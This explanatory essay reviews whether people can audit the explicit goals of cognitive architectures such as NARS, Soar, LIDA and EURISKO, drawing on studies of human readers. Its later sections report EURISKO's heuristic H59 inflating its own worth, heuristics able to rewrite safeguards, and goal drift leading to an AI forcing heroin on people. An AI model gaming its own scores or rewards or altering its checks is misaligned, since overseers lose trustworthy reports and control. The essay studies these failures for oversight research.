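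The threshold is one of MicroPsi's modulators, settings that adjust how the agent perceives, plans and acts. Others control how ready it is to act, how much detail it considers and how often it checks its surroundings. The threshold adapts to urgency, so the agent might keep seeking food if a shop was about to close. It is also high in Bach's model of anger, in which someone has blocked a goal the agent cares about. An angry agent would therefore be harder to distract from its current motive than a calm one with the same needs.

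Mikeda and Goertzel use similar modulators in their conversational agents. They write that needs determine what an agent pursues and modulators determine how it pursues it. But the food example shows that modulators can also affect what an agent pursues, since the threshold alone determined whether the agent pursued food or company. Their own table also lists a modulator, "focus", that keeps active goals stable.

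However, their modulators don't vary arbitrarily. The agent calculates them from other parts of its state:

M = μ(N, u, S, U)

N stands for the needs, u for the urges, S for the agent's model of itself and U for its model of the user. Anyone who knew all four and the function μ could calculate the threshold. This makes the system much easier to explain, but two agents with identical needs may still behave differently because they have different models of their users.

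An auditor can explain MicroPsi's behaviour fairly well by reading its drives and modulators together. The agent's learned expectations are harder to include because there may be a great many of them.

### Competition in LIDA

LIDA has no list of drives, so an auditor must start with attention. Small programs called attention codelets scan the agent's model of its current situation, each looking for one narrow kind of content. They bring what they find into coalitions, and the coalition with the most activation wins. Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*, note that the winner is often whatever is brightest, loudest or most urgent.

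When LIDA broadcasts the contents that won the competition for attention, the schemes that match them become candidates, along with some left over from earlier cycles. LIDA then selects one action from these candidates, and no step in the process requires a master goal. Each scheme has an activation value that estimates how reliably its action produces the expected result in a given context.

LIDA agents can still have long-term goals, which Kronsted and colleagues call "distal intentions". They explain that without these, a person who loved Philly cheesesteaks would eat one whenever they were hungry. The intention to get six-pack abs can prevent this, but only if it influences the person when they choose what to eat.

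Attention can decide which goal takes effect when the agent deliberates. Franklin and colleagues base deliberation on an account by the psychologist William James. For example, a thirsty agent thinks of drinking orange juice. One codelet objects that juice is too sweet, another proposes beer, a third objects that it is too early in the day for beer, and a fourth supports juice because it is more nutritious. If no further objection wins attention, the agent drinks the juice. Kronsted and colleagues add that the agent's story about itself can also supply supporters and objectors, so an agent may stick with a difficult plan because it sees itself as someone who always gets things done.

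Such an argument could go on forever, so Franklin and colleagues suggest ways to end it. A proposal could lose activation each time it won attention, or a "timekeeper" could allow less time after each restart. Whether the agent drank juice might then depend on how quickly an objection won attention. An auditor who saw strong thirst and a liking for orange juice could make a reasonable guess about what the agent would do but could not be certain.

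Some actions involve no deliberation. In Franklin and colleagues' example, a driver swerves and brakes at the same moment they notice that another car has cut in front. The driver's long-term plans explain very little about that reaction.

LIDA is hard to test on this point because much of it remains a design. Its predecessor, IDA, implemented the various kinds of decision, but as of 2014 LIDA had only the ordinary kind, which involves no deliberation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) still describes LIDA's motivational system as part of the conceptual model, not the working software.

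### Sun's case for implicit drives

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun's architecture, CLARION, represents drives implicitly and goals as explicit symbols that the agent can reason about. It has four subsystems, one of them for motivation, and each has an explicit top level and an implicit bottom level. The two levels work at the same time, and both contribute to choosing actions.

Mikeda and Goertzel describe motivation in CLARION as depending on context, combining several influences, changing over time and varying by degree. It would be difficult to write rules for how hunger should combine with tiredness, fear and the smell of food, which is a good reason to keep drives implicit. A goal needs to be more definite so that the agent can plan for it and recognize when it has achieved it.

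If Sun is right, an auditor could read the goal "find food" but would struggle to see why the agent had adopted it or when another goal would replace it. MicroPsi's drives also change over time and vary by degrees, but each is a named quantity with a known rate of decay, which suggests that designers can avoid some of this difficulty. It is less clear that this would work if the drives affected one another in complicated ways. CLARION can't settle the question yet, since *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* notes that CLARION's own documentation calls its coverage of motivation rudimentary.

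### Reading the numbers and predicting the outcome

Supporters of these architectures can answer much of this by pointing out that importance values, thresholds and activations are all stored numbers, so a program can record them along with the goals. Mikeda and Goertzel want motivation to exist as "inspectable control structure", and not only as text that an agent can produce about itself. Their agent selects a type of action, such as empathizing and then asking for clarification, before it writes the words. An auditor who wondered why it had said something could look up the chosen action and the state of the agent's needs at the time. The agent also sums up that state in ordinary terms such as "concern" or "curiosity".

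This works well for explaining behaviour afterwards. If a MicroPsi agent abandoned its search for food, a reader could explain why from a log that showed motive strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.05.

Developers can log a neural network's numbers too, but the designers of a cognitive architecture named many of its numbers and fixed what they do, so an auditor who finds 0.05 under "selection threshold" knows what it means. This advantage is smaller in OpenCog, where a goal's importance may depend on thousands of Atoms with no English names.

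Predicting behaviour is harder than explaining it. An auditor doesn't know what the agent will encounter next, and some of these systems make partly random choices. When two motives are almost equally strong, a small difference can change what the agent does.

Mikeda and Goertzel try to limit the effect of small differences. They adopt a stability condition from MetaMo, a mathematical framework for motivation:

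d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε,  with c < 1

Here x and y are two possible motivational states, d is the distance between them, and F is one round of updating. The condition brings the two states closer each round until only a small gap remains. They say this prevents small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour within a few cycles.

The remaining distance can still be large enough to change a decision. If the condition holds in every round, the distance eventually falls to about ε / (1 − c) or less, which is 0.1 when c = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. In the example with the low threshold, the scores for food (0.65) and company (0.70) differed by only 0.05. Two copies of the agent could therefore satisfy the condition and still choose differently.

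In a related proof for OpenCog, Ikle' and colleagues show that importance values settle at a fixed point with suitable settings. But the proof follows a single Atom through rent, wages and the decision whether to spread importance, and doesn't include the exchange of importance between Atoms. They also say that settling isn't always desirable, because in some contexts the network should be free to evolve more spontaneously.

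An engineer could instead copy an agent's whole memory, run the copy many times in slightly different situations, and count how often it switched goals. This also works for a neural network, but with MicroPsi the engineer could also see how close the agent was to switching. In the food example, the agent seeks company whenever the threshold adds less than 0.1, so an auditor could set an alarm for when the threshold neared that value. For the preschool robot, a similar alarm would have to track the link between the toy and the learning goal, and every other link that could carry importance to either goal.

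## Whether people read explicit goals correctly

A log of an agent's goals, drives and thresholds helps an auditor only if the auditor understands what each entry does. Readers can misunderstand entries even when they are short and in English. Experienced NARS programmers misread a two-word goal, and experiments on other readers have given mixed results.

### McDermott's warning about labels

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against trusting such labels in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). AI programmers liked to name parts of their programs "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND". McDermott objected that a programmer who does this assumes, without showing it, that the program does what the name suggests. The programmer may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", he wrote in a passage reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023). He proposed renaming the part "G0034"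 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it performed part of understanding.

The same test works on a cognitive architecture. If someone renames OpenCog's goal "please the teacher" to G0034, a reader can interpret it only from its links to other Atoms. If those links lead the robot to do whatever makes the teacher say "well done", G0034 is a goal of getting praise, and its English name was misleading.

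NARS does better on part of this test. It marks a goal with an exclamation mark, and published rules define what the system does with any sentence that ends in one. The words before the mark are easier to misread, particularly when one of them is "not".

### How "not hurt!" misled its readers

In Xu's example of the button and the light, the programmer writes "not hurt!" to mean that the system should avoid being hurt. The system's two beliefs and its goal have these frequencies and confidences:

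- pressing the button while the light is on leads to hurt ⟨0.7; 0.99⟩
- pressing the button leads to no hurt ⟨0.9; 0.99⟩
- not hurt! ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩

A sensible agent would not press the button, because pressing it will probably hurt when the light is on, and there is no threat to remove when the light is off.

NARS instead derives the goal "press!", because pressing usually leads to "not hurt". The standard deduction formula gives this goal a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.88. Its expectation is 0.85, which would be enough to make the hospital robot act.

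The belief about the light gives only a weaker reason not to press, so the system may press even when the light is on.

Most actions are not followed by pain, so a robot that had often hummed without coming to harm would have as good a reason to hum as to press the button.

Xu traces the fault to two readings of the negation. With D again standing for the system's overall desired state, "not hurt!" could mean either of these:

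(not hurt) ⇒ D

hurt ⇒ (not D)

On the first reading, the absence of hurt is something to bring about, and anything that leads to it is worth doing. On the second, hurt is something to avoid. Programmers meant the second, but the system's rules applied the first. The second had no formal meaning because nobody had defined the opposite of D.

Xu defines the anti-goal and writes it with an inverted exclamation mark, as in "hurt¡". Anything that leads to an anti-goal becomes one too, so the system derives an anti-goal of pressing the button when the light is on.

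The new notation greatly reduces the system's desire to press, even though its beliefs stay the same. In NARS, believing that pressing leads to no hurt with a frequency of 0.9 is equivalent to believing that it leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.1. Under Xu's rule, this belief and "hurt¡" give an aversion to pressing with a frequency of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.10. Expressed as a desire to press, that is an expectation of 0.54, close to indifference, compared with 0.85 under the old notation. When the light is on, the belief about the light gives an expectation of about 0.40, which counts against pressing.

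Xu adds an operation called "prevent" for cases where an agent has to act to avoid harm, such as turning on a fan to stop a machine from overheating. Before the system concludes that the fan prevents overheating, it needs evidence that the machine stays cool with the fan on and overheats with it off. The old notation didn't require this comparison, so the button got credit for preventing pain that was never going to occur.

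Xu tested the scheme on a minimal system in four situations, in which pressing the button produced food, caused hurt, prevented hurt or prevented food. For the first 80 of 160 cycles in each run, the system tried both pressing and not pressing. After that, its derived goals controlled the button. As Xu had predicted, it pressed to get food and to prevent hurt, and didn't press in the other two situations. But the beliefs in each test all favored the same choice, so none of the tests repeated the original conflict between 0.9 and 0.7.

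This example counts for and against explicit goals. Specialists misunderstood "not hurt!" even though they could see the whole sentence. Yet Xu found the fault by following the rules on paper, without having to see a robot press the wrong button. To find a similar fault in a trained network, researchers would probably have to run it and study its activations. But reading the goal alone was not enough, because the fault appeared only when Xu combined the goal with the beliefs and inference rules.

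### Showing people a robot's drives

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether ordinary people understand a robot better when they can see its drives. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches an area for people. It has six drives, each with a priority and a condition that activates it:

- Sleep, which saves battery power
- Protect Motors, which stops the robot and signals for help if it gets stuck
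- Moving So Look, which keeps it scanning for obstacles as it moves
- Detect Human
- Emergency Avoid, which backs it away from nearby obstacles
- Roam

A screen showed R5's drives as a diagram and highlighted each one as it became active. An auditor of MicroPsi might see something similar, though R5's drives don't learn.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. The video included the diagram for 23 of them. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. The screen was switched on for 27 of them. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, for instance why its lights flashed. A researcher scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

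| Experiment | People | Average score without display | Average score with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| In person | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 |

Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013), and they favour explicit goals. The viewers had no training and nobody explained the diagram to them, yet their scores nearly doubled within a few minutes.

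Even so, the better of the two scores with the display was only 59% of the maximum. Many people who saw the drives still misunderstood the robot, including some with degrees in science or engineering. One of these graduates wondered whether it was making a 3D map of the area and might then throw something into a bucket. The video also highlighted the Sleep drive whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person in that group mentioned sleep when asked why the robot kept stopping. This was partly because some people thought the question referred to the robot's brief pauses to look around. Wortham and colleagues reworded the question for the second experiment, and six people answered correctly.

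People's sense of understanding also improved, perhaps by more than their actual understanding, though the two are hard to compare directly. In person, 89% of those with the display said they understood the robot's objective, compared with 50% of those without it. An overseer who feels sure of a robot's objective may stop checking.

McDermott might have objected to the name of the robot's "Detect Human" drive, which becomes active when the robot is near an obstacle and senses heat that could come from a person. The robot then moves and flashes its lights to encourage the person to walk around in front of it, which would confirm the detection. Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not very accurate and that an animal could also trigger it. A viewer who read the label would understand the robot's purpose but might overestimate how well it could find people.

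Later studies with R5 had similar results. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud, which improved understanding about as much as the screen had. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using other minds*, reports that average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the experiments. *Robot transparency*, by the same team as the original study, notes that even designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

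Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) displayed the diagram on a phone, beside the robot in the camera's view. Of the 20 people in each group who answered the question, 17 with the app and 11 without it said they would trust a robot like this in their home. The team quoted some people's descriptions of the robot but did not score them for accuracy, so it's unclear whether the extra trust reflected better understanding. One person who had used the app still thought the robot was occasionally taking pictures, though it had no recording equipment.

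None of these studies tested whether people could predict the robot's next action or find a faulty drive, though an auditor would need to do both.

### Checking the rules for a simple game

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a task much closer to auditing. Engineers often recommend writing an autonomous system's rules in formal logic because people can read them. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this sort of claim about temporal logic, which describes what must be true at different times. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

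They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a small grid on which a blue team was playing capture the flag, along with the rules that blue's plans had to obey. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

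An invented rule shows why this is harder than it sounds:

F[0,20](at flag) ∧ G[0,20](distance from red ≥ 2)

F means "at some time" and G means "at every time", so blue must reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay at least two squares from red. A player who reached the flag and then stood beside it would obey the rule without winning, even though the rule seems sensible.

Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the available cases, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

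People were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking after they found one winning plan. An auditor who did this would tend to approve faulty goals, which is generally worse than rejecting good ones.

Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

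Earlier studies reviewed by Siu and colleagues found similar problems among trained readers. Computer scientists who knew the specification language Z sometimes relied on everyday reasoning instead of its logic, particularly when a specification referred to real-world things. This gives McDermott some experimental support, since a familiar word seems to have encouraged people to guess. In another study, students on a formal methods course were, like the programmers who wrote "not hurt!", better at reading the notation than at working out what followed from it. They correctly interpreted 89% of Z's symbols, but only 79% of its logical implications and 63% of its incomplete operations.

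In a follow-up, *Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by using active learning, a standard teaching method.

These results are evidence against the idea that people can check an agent just because its rules are in a readable language. They apply less directly to stored goals. A NARS goal such as "the door is open" is much shorter than the rules in the experiment, which contained 17 to 49 symbols. The task was also new to all the participants, who could earn at most $50 and lost nothing by approving a bad rule. Siu and colleagues therefore don't use their figures to estimate how well people would check real robots.

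Software could also have done much of this work. A model checker like the one that verified the platoon vehicles can search for a losing plan without fatigue and without stopping at the first winning one. But someone must first define winning in logic, and if that definition left out bringing the flag home, the proof would be valid but would establish the wrong property.

### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

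Another way to test readability is to give people a formula and see whether it helps them use a system's advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only the results. The simplest version used two facts about each apartment:

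price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight facts. With one deliberate exception, every version of the model gave the same rounded price for each apartment in the experiments, so differences between groups generally reflected what people could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those who could see the two-part formula were best at predicting what price the model would give. This favours explicit goals, because an auditor also wants to predict what a system will do.

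The team then showed people an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the national average, had the same result.

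In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned there was a model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the formula again corrected mistakes less. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

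Too much detail seems to have caused other problems. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight parts of the longer formula were the worst at guessing the model's prices and made the least accurate estimates of their own.

However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the formula to design the test. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose an apartment that would expose the mistake. As with Xu's button, people could find the fault by studying the rules in advance and looking for errors. The participants had to judge one apartment after another, which is more like supervising an agent while it works.

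Before looking at an agent's goals, a supervisor could write down what the agent ought to do, as in the third experiment. If the hospital robot's supervisor had first noted that fire doors should stay shut, the goal of propping one open would have been harder to overlook, even with three sensible reasons beside it.

These experiments tested members of the public on simple price formulas, and the team warns that results might differ with experts or other kinds of model. A price model also has no goals, so the results show how people use a visible mechanism but are only indirect evidence of how they would read an agent's goals.

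### From six drives to thousands of goals

A reader who understood 99% of entries correctly would probably read all six of R5's drives correctly but would misread about 10 goals in a list of 1,000. Combinations grow much faster than the list does, since six drives form 15 pairs and 1,000 goals form 499,500, not counting the beliefs that connect them. The fault in Xu's example came from a single goal and the beliefs about one button.

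Wortham and colleagues made their display easier to read by hiding most of the robot's plan and showing mainly the six drives. With thousands of goals, a program would have to choose which ones to show. Sorting them by strength is a reasonable start, but in the fire-door example it would have put the three harmless goals above the dangerous one until shortly before the robot acted.

Most people in these experiments, however, were untrained and had only minutes to look. Professional auditors could spend weeks on one agent, use software to trace goals, and get better with practice. In the research on Z, years of experience predicted accurate reading better than the type of training did. Siu and colleagues suggest training people to find cases that break the rules, as quality inspectors and some lawyers learn to do.

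They also suggest showing rules alongside examples of the behaviour they produce, and asking people to choose among several sets of rules instead of approving or rejecting one. Both ideas would suit NARS. An auditor could run two simulated robots side by side, one with "not hurt!" and one with "hurt¡", and switch on the light. Someone who had missed the difference on paper would probably notice it if only the first robot pressed the button.

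It is not yet known whether such methods would work on a large goal store. Researchers have planted goals in language models and counted how often auditors find them, but none of the experiments on readable rules and drives has done this with a NARS or OpenCog memory containing thousands of entries. That would be a fairer test of explicit goals than a robot with six drives, particularly if one group of auditors saw the English names and another saw only labels like G0034.

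## Whether goals stay readable as the system learns

In the experiments on readers, the robots and rules stayed the same while people studied them. But an architecture that keeps learning will gradually fill up with entries that no person wrote. EURISKO and Soar, two older symbolic systems that write their own rules, give some idea of what those entries might be like.

### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

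EURISKO was a program for discovering new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored all its knowledge in "units", each about half a page of named slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, listed the gun's type, its effect in battle, and who had created the unit and when.

Two of the slots held scores out of 1,000, both starting at 500. "Worth" measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to withstand the gun. "MyWorth" measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO, and it fell to 400 after EURISKO had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

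Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could change or create others. When EURISKO began work on the game, Lenat's name was in every "MyCreator" slot. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how more and more of these slots came to hold a heuristic's name instead.

The game was Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Over some 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit.

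This is good evidence that a person can read rules that a program has written and use them to steer it. But Lenat had designed the program, so he was unusually well prepared to read them. He also rewarded rules partly for being understandable, which must have made the collection easier to read.

Even Lenat could not understand H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, by reading it. H59 had quickly reached a worth of 999, and he and his colleagues were excited to find out why. They had to monitor it as it ran to learn that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture.

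Readable storage helped them to some extent. H59 had a name and a conspicuous score, and they could watch that one rule in action, whereas similar behavior in a trained network might be spread over many weights. But they investigated H59 because it seemed to be a success, and they might never have looked at it if it had given itself only enough credit to reach a score of 600.

Readability also didn't prevent H59 from arising or gaining influence. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

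Another heuristic was that all the heuristics EURISKO had made were terrible and should be deleted. Anyone could have understood it. By luck, it was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

A clear rule can also give the wrong idea of why a program behaves as it does. EURISKO derived a rule from the energy gun's failures that a weapon unable to hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the gun's main problem had been armour. An auditor who read the rule would have been misled about why EURISKO had stopped using the gun.

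EURISKO changed the vocabulary in which it stored its knowledge. When it designed computer circuits, the slot called "Parts" filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. EURISKO replaced it with narrower slots such as "Gates" and "DopedRegions", so an auditor searching for "Parts" would no longer have found anything. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it discovered.

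Lenat and EURISKO gradually broke up large blocks of code into labelled pieces, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO's changes to its heuristics did not often produce useful new ones until the code had been broken up this way. In this program, at least, small labelled parts made learning easier and probably helped human readers too, so readability did not have to come at the expense of ability.

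### How Soar writes its own rules

Soar, a cognitive architecture, creates rules in a more controlled way. Its if-then rules propose, compare and carry out operators, which are actions or steps of thought. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets a subgoal to resolve it. Once it has a result, a process called chunking turns the reasoning behind it into a new rule.

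According to *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), the rule's conditions are the facts that were in working memory before the impasse and that Soar needed to reach the result, and its action is that result. The new rule then lets Soar skip both the impasse and the reasoning that followed it, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022).

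A rule the agent learns is in the same language as the rules people wrote, which helps an auditor. But one learned rule can replace hundreds of earlier steps, and the agent no longer goes through the reasoning that explained its choice. A robot that once compared several routes to a ward may now turn left without comparing them.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of the Soar manual, shows rules that two versions of Soar learned for subtraction. One rule from the older version applies when the top digits are 5, 0 and 0 and the digit to subtract is 7, and gives 3. The corresponding rule from the newer version applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next column has a zero at the top, and the column after that can be borrowed from. The older version learned 1,263 rules for the task, compared with 8 for the newer one.

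Eight general rules are quicker to read than 1,263 specific ones, but each takes more thought. Anyone can check that 10 − 7 = 3, whereas checking a general rule means working out every case it covers. The Soar manual's page on *explain* says that the newer method makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed".

A learned rule can also be too general if its conditions leave out something that affected the original choice. In Soar, programmers can mark an operator as "worst", so that the system selects it only after trying everything else. Suppose the hospital robot runs on Soar and its programmers have marked going through the fire door as the worst route. One day every other route is blocked, and the robot reasons that it should use the door. Chunking might then produce the rule "if the ward is beyond the fire door, go through the fire door", with no condition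 about the other routes. The robot would then use the door every day, although its goals and the "worst" mark had not changed.

To avoid such mistakes, Soar can also trace the preferences that led it to select an operator and add the facts behind them as conditions in the rules it learns, which makes those rules narrower.

An auditor could easily miss the fault in the fire-door rule, because the rule is missing a condition but contains nothing false. To find the fault, they would need to know how Soar formed the rule. Soar's explanation tool can show this if a developer has set it to record the learning. In the manual's example, an agent that moves blocks has learned a rule with 14 conditions and 2 actions, and the tool traces it back to five rule firings. The developer can open each firing, see which earlier rule supplied each fact, and switch between the general form and the particular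 values that matched. The tool also shows whether Soar had to repair the rule.

Nobody can get a comparable history for a behavior that a neural network has learned. However, the tool explains one rule at a time, in Soar's own notation, to people who already know how Soar works. An auditor of an agent with thousands of learned rules would first have to guess which ones to examine.

Chunking is off by default, so developers can keep a Soar agent's rules as they wrote them, but the agent then doesn't learn new rules this way. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* mentions a compromise in which Soar had to learn a rule several times before using it, which researchers adopted to model human learning more closely. The same delay could give an auditor time to check new rules before they took effect.

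### How many ways a plan tree can run

A set of readable plans can produce far more behaviours than anyone could check one by one, even if people wrote all the plans. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts the different ways a BDI agent can pursue a goal. The agent tries the goal's plans one at a time until one succeeds or none is left. A plan succeeds only if all its steps do, and each step is an action or a subgoal. Every distinct sequence of successful and failed actions is one behaviour.

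Suppose each plan for a goal can succeed in b ways and fail in a ways. Let S(j) and F(j) be the number of ways in which a goal with j plans can succeed and fail. With no plans, S(0) = 0 and F(0) = 1. Adding a plan gives

S(j + 1) = (j + 1) × (b + a × S(j))

F(j + 1) = (j + 1) × a × F(j)

The factor j + 1 appears because the agent can try any of its j + 1 plans first. In the formula for success, that plan can succeed in b ways. It can also fail in a ways, and the agent must then succeed with one of the other j plans.

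One of their examples has a top goal with two plans. Each plan consists of an action, a subgoal and another action, and each subgoal has two plans that contain a single action. The calculation starts at the bottom:

- **Subgoal:** A single action can succeed in one way and fail in one way, so a = b = 1. This gives S(1) = 1 and S(2) = 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, while F(2) = 2.
- **Plan for the top goal:** It succeeds in 4 ways, one for each way its subgoal can succeed. It fails in 7 ways, because the first action can fail (1), the subgoal can fail (2), or the last action can fail after the subgoal has succeeded (4).
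- **Top goal:** Now a = 7 and b = 4, so S(1) = 4 and S(2) = 2 × (4 + 7 × 4) = 64. The number of failures is F(2) = 2 × 7 × 7 = 98.

A tree with only three goals and eight actions allows 162 behaviours. Winikoff and Cranefield built the tree in JACK, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) platform used in industry, and got the same number of behaviours.

If the agent learned a third plan of the same shape for its top goal, the formula would give 3 × (4 + 7 × 64) = 1,356 ways to succeed and 3 × 7 × 98 = 2,058 ways to fail, or 3,414 in all. The auditor would have about 50% more to read, but the number of behaviours would be 21 times as large.

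A tree with 62 actions allows about 6 trillion successful behaviours and 18 trillion unsuccessful ones. If the agent can't try another plan after a failure, the numbers fall to 128 and 614. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a tree with 57 goals that the carmaker Daimler had used to manage a business process. They estimated that it allowed at least a trillion behaviours, even if each of its lowest-level plans was a single action.

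These numbers make the agent look harder to read than it is. Many of the 3,414 behaviours differ only in which plan the agent tried first, and all of them serve the same goal. Being able to try other plans also makes the agent more reliable. In one calculation, in which each action failed 5% of the time, agents with this ability failed at their goal less than 1% of the time, compared with 30% to 98% for agents without it, depending on the depth of the tree.

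Still, an auditor who approves each plan separately hasn't necessarily approved their combinations. A plan that is safe on its own may be unsafe after another plan has failed halfway through and, for instance, left a door open.

Winikoff later used a less demanding standard in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), requiring tests to follow every branch of the program at least once but not every path. For the tree with 62 actions, this takes only 141 tests. Winikoff regards this standard as a minimum, because an agent's earlier actions can affect what happens later. Assuming a realistic amount of error handling in the ordinary programs, BDI programs were still harder to test by this standard than ordinary programs of the same size in three of the four cases he compared.

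Testers can also focus on the behaviour they care about most. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents met particular requirements. They applied the method to a working simulation of civilian behaviour in a bushfire and found requirements that it didn't meet.

### When the meaning of a goal changes

As an agent learns, it may add rules and plans while its goals keep their original meaning. Herd, Read and colleagues argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that learning can also change what an agent is in effect trying to do.

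They distinguish two ways this can happen without the agent intending it. In "motivation drift", the motives themselves change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. In "representation drift", the agent interprets the world differently, so the same goal applies to different things. Someone who decides that cows are pets may start protecting cows, even though their belief that pets deserve protection hasn't changed.

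A goal store should make motivation drift easier to notice. If a NARS goal persists after the purpose it first served is gone, an auditor can still find it in memory. Representation drift is harder to notice because the system's interpretation of a goal changes while the goal's entry stays the same. If OpenCog's preschool robot came to believe that quiet teachers are pleased, it might try to stop its teacher from talking, but an auditor who compared its goal list with last year's would find "please the teacher" unchanged.

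Herd and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an AI starts out making people happy in conventional ways. As it learns more, it decides that forcing heroin on them would achieve its goal better.

Designers might try to prevent motivation drift by fixing the agent's goals and not letting it value anything else for its own sake. Herd and colleagues think this would make representation drift more dangerous, because everything would depend on how the agent interpreted a few fixed terms. They suggest that people have some protection because their subgoals acquire value of their own. For example, a Christian who loses their faith may still want to help the poor. If Herd and colleagues are right, a short, permanent list of goals, such as Hu's Initial Weights, may be the easiest kind to read and also the most vulnerable to a change in meaning.

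They find a more humanlike motivation system attractive but worry that an agent that seeks reward might alter its own reward system. EURISKO's H59 did something similar on a small scale when it raised its own score, though nothing suggests that EURISKO planned this. They also consider having the agent check its interpretations with people. This seems sensible, but the agent would also have to interpret an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like".

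Herd and colleagues support their argument with thought experiments and examples from human life, and don't measure drift in a running architecture. However, the argument for representation drift assumes only that an agent's goals depend on its concepts and that its concepts change as it learns, and both are true of OpenCog's design.

A trained network's concepts can also change if its developers retrain it, but its weights stay fixed between rounds of training, so an auditor can spend months studying the same network. An architecture that learns continuously could change before the audit is finished.

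Auditors could check for representation drift with a fixed set of test cases. Every month, they might show the preschool robot the same 50 recordings of its teacher and note which ones it judged to show the teacher pleased. If its answers changed, the meaning of its goal would have changed too. The same test would work for a network that could make the same judgment.

### Small architectures and large networks

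People who compare a readable architecture with an unreadable network are usually also comparing a system that does little with one that does a lot. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, surveyed 84 architectures and more than 900 practical projects that used them. They warn that many agents built on an architecture show only some of the abilities its designers describe. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write rules for Soar, and its case study is a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. The language models that auditors find hard to read can write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

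The goals in these architectures may therefore be easy to read partly because the agents do so little. Work on neural networks gives this some support, since researchers have had more success reading plans in the small Sokoban network than finding hidden goals in language models. The Sokoban network's size is probably one reason, though the researchers who studied it also knew its goal.

A NARS that knew as much as a large language model might hold billions of beliefs. An auditor could still read any one of them and sort the goals by strength. But the few beliefs that together made a harmful goal likely might be about as hard to find as a hidden goal in a neural network.

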